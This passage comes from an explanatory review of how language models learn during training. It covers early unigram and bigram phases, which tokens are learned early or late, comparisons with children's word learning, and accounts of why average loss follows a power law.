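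Artificial text is useful because its entropy floor is known. The floor is 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram text and 2.04 for the bigram text (a byte is about one English letter). Knowing grammar or facts doesn't help a model predict this text. A model that has begun to rely on longer patterns will do worse, because it gives more probability to continuations that make sense.

The loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text, and then rose until about step 1,000. This supports the conclusion from the correlations, since the models first became good at predicting text with only simple statistics and then got worse at it as they adapted to real language. The loss on trigram and 4-gram text did not rise, although the trigram curve levelled off at about the same time.

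After step 1,000, the loss on unigram and bigram text fell again, particularly in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from the text being processed. To check this, they measured the loss of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model at each position in the text. Early in training, the loss was about the same throughout. After step 8,000, it was lower towards the end of the bigram text, where the model had more examples to draw on. The model predicted bigram text well at both times, but apparently for different reasons.

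Belrose and colleagues also trained versions of two small Pythia models with learning-rate warmup extended to 14,300 steps. The longer warmup did not consistently change the overall shape of the curves, so the early fall and rise are unlikely to be just a product of the learning-rate schedule.

### Why frequency comes before word pairs

Part of the explanation lies in how the loss changes a model's weights. At each position, the model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss (in nats) with respect to one token's score is

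p − 1 if that token came next

p if it did not

where p is the probability the model gave it. Averaged over many positions, the slope is the token's mean predicted probability minus its actual frequency.

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives it a probability of about 0.00002, so the average slope of the loss with respect to its score is almost exactly −0.05. This average, taken over every position in the text, pushes the score up until the model's average prediction for "the" reaches 5%.

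The slope for the pair "of the" is shallower, because only the positions after "of" contribute to it. If "of" makes up 2% of the text and "the" follows it a quarter of the time, a model that has already learned the word frequencies has an average slope of 0.02 × (0.05 − 0.25) = −0.004. This is less than a tenth as steep as the first slope, even though "of the" is one of the most common pairs in English.

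Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, observed that models output roughly the unigram distribution after a few hundred updates, and tried building this distribution in from the start. Before training a set of translation models, they set the last layer's bias, a fixed amount added to each token's score, to the logarithm of the token's frequency. The models learned more efficiently and ended up performing better. This fits the idea that the first phase consists mostly of adjusting each token's score by the same amount in every context.

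Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what comes next for a simplified transformer that has attention layers but none of the usual layers between them. Its weights start close to zero. After s steps at learning rate η, the leading terms in its weights grow as follows:

- The output weights, which turn the current token into a prediction, grow in proportion to sη.
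- The value weights, which determine what information an attention head passes on, grow in proportion to (sη)².
- The weights that determine where a head attends grow roughly in proportion to (sη)⁴.

The output weights come to hold bigram statistics. Because they grow in proportion to the number of steps, they have a head start over the weights that bring in information from earlier tokens. The entry for token i followed by token j is

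P(i) · [P(j | i) − 1/V]

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The factor P(i) means that the model learns soonest what follows the most common tokens, which fits the early appearance of "of the first". The formulas apply only near the start of training, although Im and colleagues found that the learned weights still resembled them later on.

Belrose and colleagues give a more general argument for the same order. They write the expected loss as a sum of terms that depend on increasingly complex statistics of the data, and prove that for text these statistics are equivalent to n-gram frequencies. At the start of training, the more complex terms tend to be much smaller, so the simpler terms should matter first. They present this as an intuition and don't prove that training must follow this order. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions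 of increasing complexity*, had already found a similar progression in image classifiers, so it is not unique to language.

### Why training can pause at each stage

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why a model might learn single tokens, pairs and longer sequences in stages, with a pause at each, rather than in one continuous process. They show that a network that predicts as well as possible from a short context can be at a near-stationary point, where the slope of the loss is close to zero in every direction. Gradient descent follows the slope, so it makes little progress there.

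Suppose, for example, that the next token is A with probability 0.9 after the pair AA and 0.1 after the pair BA, and that the two pairs are equally common. Both pairs end in A, so a model that uses only the last token does best by predicting A with probability 0.5. That is 0.4 too low after AA and 0.4 too high after BA. The two errors cancel on average, so no adjustment based on the last token alone can improve the predictions.

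To do better, the model must use the token two positions back. An attention head in the first layer has to copy that token, and weights in the second layer have to use the copy. If neither part is active, changing just one has no effect on the output, so the slope of the loss is zero for both, even though changing them together would lower it. Random variation between batches, or a slight curve in the loss, eventually moves the weights far enough for the two parts to start reinforcing each other.

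Varre and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of five tokens on sequences of 32 tokens, in which each token depended on the previous two. At first, both heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. The loss then dropped to a plateau, where both heads attended to the previous token and the model predicted like a bigram model. After a second drop, one head had switched to the token two places back, which gave the model the information it needed for trigram predictions.

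The theory applies less directly to ordinary pre-training. The slope becomes exactly zero only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, and the proof covers a simplified network. Each sequence in the experiment also had its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the model had to count patterns within it. A model trained on web text can instead store the statistics of English in its weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on a limited set of random processes, where both strategies are possible. The networks used different internal circuits for each strategy. In networks that generalized to new processes, the theory accounts for a sharp change from using single-token statistics to using pair statistics.

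The near-stationary points also don't explain why models learn to use the previous token first. In the task that Varre and colleagues studied, the token two places back is just as informative, and a model that used only that token could get stuck in the same way. In real text, adjacent words are especially informative. In Jurafsky and Martin's *Wall Street Journal* models, the first word of context improved prediction far more than the second. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) uses an artificial task in which some past positions likewise matter more than others, and again describes learning as a series of moves between near-stationary points.

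### Do the networks compute n-grams?

A high correlation with an n-gram model does not show that a network contains one, because any good predictor of English will agree with 5-gram counts to some extent when both reflect the same language. The rise and fall of the unigram and bigram correlations is better evidence, since general improvement would not explain the fall, but it still concerns only the model's output. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can give a token the same surprisal at two checkpoints for different reasons, perhaps the word's frequency at one and more complex reasoning at the other.

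The agreement between architectures adds to this doubt. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV use earlier text in different ways, so if they make nearly the same predictions, we cannot tell from the predictions which mechanism produced them. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the task of next-word prediction may be the main cause of the phases.

A high R² can also hide large differences in ability. Suppose surprisal has a standard deviation of 4 bits across words, or a variance of 16. One model has learned a grammatical rule that lowers surprisal by 3 bits on 1% of words, and another hasn't. The rule contributes only about 0.09 to the variance, or 0.6% of the total. Three simple predictors could explain nearly the same share of the variance in both models, even though one makes errors any reader would notice. In the actual data, R² fell the most in the largest Pythia models, which were also beginning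 to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Much of the larger models' advantage is therefore probably in the variance that the three predictors don't explain.

The best evidence that networks compute something like n-grams comes from examining their weights. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to a billion weights for a small set of weights that could make bigram predictions on its own. They trained a mask that kept some weights at their original values and set the rest to zero. The training rewarded the mask for matching the bigram probabilities and penalized it for keeping many weights. The mask always kept the embeddings, which convert tokens to and from the network's internal numbers.

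About 10 million weights were enough to approximate bigram predictions, whatever the size of the model. In the billion-weight Pythia model, the surprisals of the best subnetwork correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.987, compared with 0.632 for the full model. A subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding weights still reached 0.959. The largest share of these weights was in the first layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. This suits bigram predictions, which need only the current token.

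The search could have assembled a bigram model from weights that normally do something else. Even in untrained models, it found subnetworks that could predict bigrams to some extent, though their correlations were lower. Chang and Bergen therefore removed the bigram weights from the trained models. The loss rose sharply, and the models generated a single common token over and over. Removing the same number of random weights, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. A separate search selected the weights that best preserved the full model's predictions, and these overlapped with the bigram weights 15 times more than expected by chance.

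The subnetworks continued to match bigram predictions closely after the full model's bigram phase had ended. In the billion-weight Pythia model, they matched bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps later than the full model did. At the end of training, a subnetwork of 500,000 weights still had a correlation of 0.919 with bigrams, down from 0.949 at step 4,000. A fall in the full model's correlation therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost what it learned about word pairs. Later layers may be adding to an initial prediction based on the current token.

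*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for word frequency. The outputs of two Pythia models were closest to the unigram distribution at steps 128 and 256, then moved away from it. Even afterwards, a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal activity, could predict each token's frequency with high accuracy. This shows that the information is still present, but not that the model uses it. The experiments that removed weights give stronger evidence of use, but they cover only bigrams. It is not yet known whether networks have similar parts for the later 3-, 4- and 5-gram phases.

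## Which tokens are learned early and which late?

Models learn common tokens early and rare tokens late. Frequency predicts when a model will learn a token so well that other simple properties of the text add almost nothing. It is a much weaker guide to whether the model will later get worse at predicting that token, which depends more on how well the token fits the few words before it. Frequency also matters far more for models than for children learning to talk.

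### What predicts a token's learning curve?

Chang and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each measure of the curve, using their million tokens in context. They added six predictors one at a time and recorded how much more of the variance each explained. The first was the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text, and the second was its 5-gram log-probability. These two are correlated (r = 0.63), so the researchers kept only the part of the 5-gram probability that frequency does not account for. "York" after "the city of New" would score high on this adjusted measure, because it is far more likely there than its overall frequency suggests.

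The table gives the percentage of variance that each predictor added for three of the measures. Totals can differ from the sums because of rounding.

| Predictor added | Age of acquisition | Forgettability | Final surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | 76.3 | 8.3 | 26.8 |
| 5-gram probability | 0.1 | 14.9 | 32.5 |
| Length of the context | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Frequency of the words in the context | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
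| Variety of words the token appears near | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Part of speech | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| All six | 78.1 | 27.2 | 61.2 |

Every predictor was statistically significant for every measure, but with a million data points even a trivial effect would be, so the effect sizes are more informative. Frequency accounts for nearly all of what the predictors explain about age of acquisition. For forgettability, 5-gram probability adds almost twice as much explanatory power as frequency provides. Higher values of either reduce forgetting. Once a model assigns a high probability to "York" after "the city of New", later training will rarely lower it. An unusual continuation is more likely to be forgotten, because the model may lower its probability as it learns what normally follows.

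The other effects are small. Tokens with more text before them reach lower final surprisals, which shows that the models use the extra text, but the models learn these tokens slightly later and forget them more. When the context is made up of common words, the models learn tokens earlier and more stably, but final surprisals are higher. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because descriptions of ordinary situations leave more possibilities open for the next word. The models learn tokens that appear near many different words slightly later and are more likely to forget them. Variety also seems to hinder word learning in young children, although it helps older children and adults.

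Nouns end with lower surprisals than verbs but take longer to learn, requiring about 26% more steps (0.10 on the logarithmic scale) with the other predictors held constant. Models learn interjections early, and these stay stable even though their final surprisal is high. Later pieces of a split word reach low surprisals but are more forgettable than tokens that form a whole word. Chang and colleagues plot the "lane" in "fastlane" as an example of high forgettability.

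### Why an early date can mislead

A token's 5-gram probability has a tiny effect on its age of acquisition, in an unexpected direction. Tokens that fit the preceding words better have slightly later ages of acquisition. Chang and colleagues attribute this to tokens that fit badly and that the models never learn well, such as the 122 very improbable tokens with very early ages of acquisition. For 89% of those 122 tokens, surprisal reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps, while the models were learning word frequencies. It then rose by more than 2.5 bits and fluctuated for the rest of the run.

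Token frequency explains the early minimum in surprisal. If a token makes up 1 in 30,000 training tokens, its surprisal starts at 15.6 bits and falls to 14.9 once the model has learned how common it is. The model then learns that a different token usually follows the preceding words, and the surprisal can climb above its starting level. The halfway rule dates the token's acquisition to that first small dip.

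A similar problem affects tokens that the model does learn. If "the" makes up 5% of a text, predicting it from frequency alone gives a surprisal of 4.3 bits in every context. Suppose its surprisal after "in the middle of" eventually falls to 0.6 bits. The halfway threshold is then 8.1 bits, which the curve passes before the model has learned anything about that phrase. The age of acquisition therefore reflects when the model learned that "the" is common, and it would be much the same in any other sentence.

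Token frequency alone must account for part of the 76%. A token with a minimum surprisal of 3.6 bits has a threshold of 9.6 bits, which a model can reach without using context if the token makes up more than about 1 in 780 of the text. Few tokens are that common, but together they make up a large share of ordinary English. Comparing each curve with the token's unigram surprisal would help identify these cases, because a model has to use context to get well below that level.

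### Learning times in a larger model

This problem mostly doesn't affect the evidence from Wang and colleagues, because the frequency phase takes up very little of their linear time axis. They grouped tokens from the validation text of their 1.5-billion-weight model and compared the groups' mean learning times.

The model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics and knowledge-oriented text, followed by question answering, explicit reasoning and finally code. All these kinds of text were mixed together throughout training, so the order of the data does not explain the order of learning. The drops were similar across domains, with median sizes between 0.79 and 0.86 and almost the same average shape when aligned by learning time.

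Mean learning time also fell as token frequency rose, with minor fluctuations. This supports Chang and colleagues' main result, using a different measure and a model twelve times as large. But a trend in group means does not show how well frequency predicts the learning time of a single token, so there is no figure to compare with the 76%.

For the third comparison, Wang and colleagues found the shortest stretch of preceding text that recovers 90% of the model's full-context performance on each token. "Holmes" after "Sherlock" might need only one word, while the name of a character who returns at the end of a scene might depend on a mention 300 tokens earlier. Mean learning time rose steadily with the length needed, up to the group that needed more than 256 tokens. The progression from short to long n-grams seems to continue well beyond five tokens.

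This doesn't necessarily conflict with the regressions, in which context length added only 0.1 points for age of acquisition. Chang and colleagues measured how much text came before the token, not how much of that text is needed to predict it. For example, "Holmes" may have 120 tokens before it, but predicting it may depend on only one of them.

The three trends probably overlap. Code is full of rare names, many of them defined far above, so it might be learned late because of frequency and context length rather than anything specific to programming. Each domain's share of the training text could matter too. Wang and colleagues mention corpus balance as one possible reason why Chinese tokens were learned slightly later than English ones. Separating these influences would require a regression that includes all of them, or training runs with different data mixtures.

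### How does this compare with children?

Developmental psychologists also use the term "age of acquisition", for the age at which half of children say a word. Their data come mostly from a standard checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) compared children with GPT-2 and three other kinds of network on 611 words from this checklist. They averaged each word's surprisal over up to 512 occurrences at every checkpoint, then applied the halfway rule to the resulting curve to find the word's age of acquisition.

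| | GPT-2 | Children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent words | Earlier | Earlier |
| Words found in longer sentences | Later | Later |
| Words with more letters | Earlier | Later |
| Concrete words | No significant effect | Earlier |
| Word class, allowing for frequency | Verbs before nouns, function words last | Nouns before verbs, function words last |
| Variance explained by all five | 92% | 43% |

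Frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variance in when the four networks learned words, and 1% in children. The networks' figure is higher than the 76% for single tokens, presumably because averaging over many sentences removes most of the influence of context. The children's figure understates the role of frequency, because function words such as "if" are very common in speech but children say them late. Frequency matters more for children among words of the same kind.

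The first words the networks learned included "the", "of" and "she", and the last included "giraffe", "popsicle" and "yum". Children's first words included "daddy", "ball" and "yum". Chang and Bergen conclude that word statistics alone cannot explain why children learn concrete nouns early, and that this probably reflects experience of objects and people. They are less sure why the networks learn longer words earlier, since the networks have no information about spelling. They suggest that short words are harder to predict because they tend to have more meanings.

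The networks were trained on books and Wikipedia, where "yum" is rare, so their difference from children could have come from the text. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, tested this by training GPT-2 models on three collections, one consisting entirely of speech to children. They also added measures of the probability a model gives a word where it does not belong, because a model that predicted "the" everywhere would do well on every real occurrence of "the". Across all nine measures and all three collections, the correlation between when models and children learned words was never above 0.31.

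Frequency was still the best predictor for most of these measures in the models trained on the largest collection, but it was not clearly better than the other factors in those trained on speech to children. The weaker effect may not be due to the kind of language, because the speech collection was also the smallest, at 29 million tokens, and many curves had not settled by the end of training.

Two later studies used language models to predict when children learn words. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) replaced word frequency as a predictor with surprisals from fully trained models, some of them trained on recordings from children's homes. None predicted the ages at which children learn words better than frequency did. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) added the order in which models learned the words to frequency,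 concreteness and word class, but this did not improve the predictions by the standard they had set in advance.

The effect of each new exposure to a word also seems to differ. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, describes a child's ability at age t as

ability = baseline + κ · log t

An exponent κ of 1 means each exposure counts the same at any age, and a higher value means later exposures count for more. Estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five datasets covering 1,841 children, but clustered around 1 for GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words of speech to children. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times. If older children need so few examples, the total number of times they have heard a word should matter less, which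 may help explain why frequency predicts their learning so poorly. Part of the acceleration could reflect a growing ability to speak, since the checklist records the words children say.

### What does frequency explain?

Word frequency correlates with many other properties of words. On the checklist, more concrete words tend to be rarer in the networks' training text (r = −0.64), as do longer words (r = −0.49). In the data of Ficarra and colleagues, concreteness alone explains 30% of the variance in when a model learns a word, as measured by ordinary surprisal. Frequency alone explains 61.4%, and adding concreteness and three other predictors raises this only to 61.6%. Nearly all of the apparent effect of concreteness therefore overlaps with that of frequency.

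Two measures can seem more closely related than they are because both vary with word frequency. Chang and Bergen found that a word's age of acquisition correlated at 0.88 to 0.92 with the lowest surprisal the network reached on it. After they removed the influence of frequency from both measures, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

A regression cannot show that rarity itself causes the delay. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* by changing frequency directly. They started with about 5,000 images of each handwritten digit, then added the same total number of images divided into about 10,000 new classes of five images each. The new images were copies of the old ones with a small barcode in the corner. Plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion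 to the slope of the loss, made almost no progress on the rare classes.

Their simplified model shows why. If a class makes up a fraction π of the data and the step size is α, the share of the initial error that remains after t steps is

(1 − απ)^t

The most common class limits α, because a larger step would make training unstable. If that class makes up 5% of the data, α can be at most about 20. With α at 20, the error on a class with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 falls by 2% per step and takes 34 steps to halve. For a class with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, halving the error takes about 3,500 steps.

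The delay also depends on the training algorithm. Adam, which is widely used for language models, rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its slopes, so weights with small slopes still move. Adam made progress on both the common and the rare images. Kunstner and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam improved on all of them. Chang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used Adam and still found that rare tokens were learned later, so Adam evidently weakens the effect of frequency without removing it.

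Other training choices also affect rare tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking the weights, harms predictions of rare tokens more than predictions of frequent ones, and that this doesn't show in the average loss. The tokenizer determines which tokens are rare. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a larger vocabulary lowered the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raised it on the rarest 20,000.

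Frequency also cannot explain why a model learns the same token earlier in one sentence than in another, because the token's frequency is the same in both. In the regressions by Chang and colleagues, the six predictors explain 78% of the variance in age of acquisition and 27% in forgettability. Chance accounts for little of the rest. Across pairs of runs, ages of acquisition correlate at 0.84 on average and forgettability at 0.79. The regressions used averages over five runs, so by a standard formula for the reliability of averages, only about 4% of the variance in age of acquisition and 5% in forgettability would be noise. About 18% of the variance in age of acquisition and 68% in forgettability therefore recurs from run to run without a known cause.

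## Why is the average loss smooth when single tokens improve in steps?

The average loss is smooth because different tokens improve at different times. In a test text of a million tokens, a 4-bit drop on one token lowers the mean by only 0.000004 bits, so the drops of many tokens merge into a steady decline. The decline's power-law shape is harder to explain, because almost any spread of learning times gives a smooth average but only certain spreads give a power law. Researchers disagree about whether such a spread comes from the structure of language or from the way networks learn.

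### Three hypotheses

Wang and colleagues considered three possible sources of the power law:

- Training dynamics as a whole produce it, through the optimization algorithm, the learning-rate schedule or noise.
- The loss on each token follows its own power law, and the average inherits that shape.
- The model learns different tokens at different times, and the distribution of those times gives the average its shape.

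They argue that the average loss is smooth because different tokens are learned at different times. In three runs with different seeds, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same point each time, which they count as evidence against training dynamics as the explanation. They also point out that the loss curves of single tokens do not look like power laws.

Neither argument is conclusive. Agreement between seeds rules out chance as the explanation, but the algorithm or the schedule could still be responsible, and *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* found that power laws fit many single tokens well. The case for learning times therefore depends mostly on whether they can explain the shape of the average loss in detail.

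### From single drops to the slope of the average

In the sigmoid fit, a token's loss falls by an amount Δ around its learning time τ. Its rate of fall is therefore a pulse that peaks at τ, is close to zero elsewhere and has an area of Δ. Because the average loss L is the mean of the token losses, its rate of fall is the mean of their pulses:

−dL/da = (1/N) · Σ pulseᵢ(a)

Here a is the amount of training and N the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues then make an approximation. They replace every token's pulse with the average pulse g, shifted to that token's learning time:

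−dL/da ≈ (1/N) · Σ g(a − τᵢ) = ∫ p(τ) · g(a − τ) dτ

The function p(τ) is the distribution of learning times, which the paper calls the learning-time spectrum. The integral is a convolution, so it spreads each token's contribution over the width of the pulse.

Suppose the pulse lowers a token's loss by a quarter of a bit in the interval before its learning time, half a bit in the interval that contains it, and a quarter of a bit in the next. In a text of 100 tokens, 40 have their learning time in interval 10, 20 in interval 11 and 10 in interval 12. During interval 11 the total loss falls by

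20 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 22.5 bits

or 0.225 bits per token.

If the pulse is much narrower than the features of p, the spreading hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

−dL/da ≈ (mean drop) × p(a)

In other words, the average loss falls fastest when the model is learning the most tokens.

### A power law made of steps

Suppose the loss on each token drops instantly from 6 bits to 2 bits when the model learns it, and the share of tokens not yet learned at time t is t^(−0.5).

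| Time | Tokens still to be learned | Average loss (bits) | Loss above the floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 25% | 3 | 1 |
| 64 | 12.5% | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The average loss is 2 + 4 · t^(−0.5), an exact power law above a floor of 2 bits. No single token's loss follows a power law, even approximately. The exponent comes entirely from the distribution of the learning times, which has density 0.5 · t^(−1.5).

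The shape of the average curve depends on when the model learns each token. If the model learned equal numbers of tokens in equal times, the average would fall in a straight line. If it learned half of the remaining tokens in each unit of time, the average would fall exponentially, with less than 1% of tokens left after seven units. Steps at different times therefore explain why the average is smooth, but not why it follows a power law.

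### What Wang and colleagues measured

They tested the formula on training steps, amount of data and model size, in more than 110 runs altogether.

| What varied | Models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One main run, 1.5 billion weights | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs with 290 million weights | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models, about 400 million to 6 billion weights | 10 billion tokens each |

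All of these models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts, whereas a dense network uses all its weights for every token. The largest models and the longest run came from separate experiments, so the 6-billion-weight models saw only a thirtieth as much text as the 1.5-billion-weight model.

Only the experiment on training steps follows one network as it learns. The others compare a series of separately trained models, so a token's "learning time" is the amount of data or the model size at which its loss drops.

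In the main run, the mean of the fitted sigmoids closely matched the measured average loss. Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found that the groups had similar pulses. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. Combining this distribution with the average pulse reproduced the slope of the average loss in the main run and in the other two experiments.

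To check whether the result depended on the mixture-of-experts design, they also trained small dense models with 19 million weights on 3 billion tokens of text. Across four combinations of training data and tokenizer, the formula reproduced the slope of the average loss with an R² of 0.955 to 0.988.

In another experiment, they set the difficulty of the data by hand. They trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions, such as additions and multiplications modulo 23, where every answer is one of 23 numbers, and counted only the loss on the answer. The expressions had ten possible lengths, and longer ones were harder. When all ten lengths were equally common, the model learned the shorter expressions first, and the average loss fell in roughly a straight line instead of a power law. The formula also worked when the frequency of expressions of length L was proportional to 1/L², which makes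 the shortest expressions about 100 times as common as the longest.

### How much of this follows from the method?

A sigmoid fit gives a learning time even to a curve that declines gradually, so the fitted times alone don't show that there were any steps.

The match with the slope of the average loss is also unsurprising. If the sigmoids fit the tokens well, their mean has to match the average loss, so the slopes have to match too. If the pulses are also narrow and the size of the drops doesn't change much over training, that slope has to resemble the distribution of learning times. A high R² therefore shows that the fits are good and the approximation is reasonable, but it doesn't do much to explain why the tokens improved when they did.

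The pulses are also similar partly because of how they are calculated. They come from sigmoids, which all have the same shape apart from their height and width, so they will look alike once aligned. Wang and colleagues compared the average pulses for seven kinds of text with the overall average and got cosine similarities of at least 0.999. But this is a lenient test, since two bell curves whose widths differ by 20% score 0.99. The medians are more informative. The median drop for each kind of text was within 5% of the overall median, and the median sharpness was within 16%.

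Wang and colleagues found that the pulses are narrow and widely spread, so the average gets its shape from the learning times. If all tokens improved gradually and together, the fits would return broad pulses with nearly the same centre. The formula would still hold, but the average would get its shape from the pulse.

Noise could still produce this pattern in tokens that improve gradually. When a sigmoid is fitted to a slow, noisy decline, it may fit a chance dip and make the decline look like a narrow drop. Running the whole analysis on artificial curves that decline gradually but have realistic noise would test for this. If it found narrow drops in these curves too, narrow drops in the real data would be little evidence of sudden improvement. A second test would be to fit sigmoids and power laws to the same tokens and compare how well they predict checkpoints left out of the fit. Wang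 and colleagues report neither test.

The arithmetic experiment partly answers the objection. Its steps are visible without any fitting, because the loss on most answers starts near that of a random guess among 23 options (4.5 bits) and ends near zero. The researchers also changed the average curve by changing the data, an effect that a flexible fit could not have produced. In another experiment, they used the learning times to choose which text to train on more often, and this made the loss fall 11% faster.

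However, each sum has a single correct answer that the model can eventually predict with certainty, which favours all-or-nothing learning. Ordinary text rarely has only one correct continuation. The steps also disappear quickly when tokens are averaged. Wang and colleagues used power laws instead of sigmoids to predict the loss on whole training samples. This is consistent with their account, because each sample contains many tokens, but we therefore cannot infer the curves of individual tokens from a smooth curve for a passage.

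### Skills that a model has or lacks

If learning times follow a power law, the quantization hypothesis may explain why. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list, and the model either has it or lacks it. They also hypothesized that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which predictions require them follow a power law.

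In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one quantum. Number the quanta from the most to the least often needed, and let the probability that a token needs quantum k be

p_k = k^(−(1+c)) / Z

where c is a positive constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tokens have one loss before the model learns their quantum and a lower loss afterwards, and the difference d is the same for all of them. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, only the tokens that need a later one still carry the extra loss:

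L − floor = d · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ d · n^(−c) / (cZ)

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The loss is now a power law in the number of quanta, but a learning curve needs it as a function of training steps. Michaud and colleagues assume that the steps needed to learn a quantum are inversely proportional to how often tokens need it. Quantum n then takes a number of steps proportional to n^(1+c), so after t steps the model has learned a number of quanta proportional to t^(1/(1+c)), and

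L − floor ∝ t^(−c/(1+c))

With c = 1, the exponent is −0.5, as in the table of steps above. The model needs the tenth quantum for 1/100 as many tokens as the first, so it takes 100 times as many steps to learn, and the twentieth takes 400 times as many. After learning ten quanta, the model still lacks the quantum needed for 5.8% of tokens, and after twenty, for 3.0%. Four times as much training therefore roughly halves the excess loss.

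The derivation assumes a power law in the data to obtain one in the loss, but it doesn't explain why quanta should have such frequencies. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reason is the layered structure of language, in which complex patterns are more numerous than simple ones but each is rarer. Suppose each level of complexity has three times as many patterns as the level below, and each pattern occurs a ninth as often. Together, the patterns at each level then affect a third as many tokens as those at the level below. If rarer patterns take proportionally longer to learn, each takes nine times as long. Every ninefold increase in training therefore cuts the unlearned share to a third, which is again a power law with an exponent of −0.5. A power law in the loss could thus arise without assuming one in the data, but the growth rates in this example are assumptions, not measurements of real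 text.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each, a network received 100 random bits and had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Other bits identified the subtask. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with c = 0.4. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly and roughly as predicted. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, later worked out a mathematical model of the same task in which each skill is a separate function.

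### Tokens that depend on several quanta

The steps are less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one quantum and polygenic if predicting it depends on several.

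Polygenic tokens, which depend on several quanta, don't necessarily disturb the power law. A token that gains 1 bit from each of three quanta lowers the average loss as much as three tokens that gain 1 bit each. As long as the gains are additive, the average depends on how often each quantum helps and by how much, not on how the gains are divided among tokens.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained networks on tasks that combine two odd-or-even decisions. The loss on one task fell to a plateau at half a bit and later to almost zero. A network that had learned only one of the two decisions could be certain of the answer half the time and had to guess the other half, so its average loss was half a bit. This matters for the single-token curves because a sigmoid fit would record only one step where the loss fell in two.

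The distribution of losses in the Pythia models also differs from that in the artificial task. Michaud and colleagues found that the losses did not split into high and low values, as they would if each token were simply learned or unlearned. Losses near zero were the most common, but most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. Much of the possible improvement is therefore in tokens that the model predicts badly, where a new skill may lower the loss a little without making the token easy to predict.

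Polygenic tokens also make the hypothesis hard to refute. A sharp drop can count as one quantum and a gradual decline as many small ones, so the shape of a curve can never refute it. Michaud and colleagues call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest assumption, and say that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They add that some sharp drops could be noise, and suggest comparing several runs with different seeds. The runs would have to be compared carefully, because averaging real steps that happen at slightly different times would also give a smooth curve. Identifying the quanta independently of the curves would give better evidence, and Michaud and colleagues attempted this by grouping tokens according to their gradients.

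### A derivation from the statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain the power law without quanta. They start from two properties of a text that researchers can measure. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. The other is how much uncertainty about the next token remains when a predictor knows the previous n tokens. They assume that both follow power laws:

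correlation at distance n ∝ n^(−β)

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

where H_n is the entropy of the next token given the previous n, and H_∞ is its limit for very long contexts.

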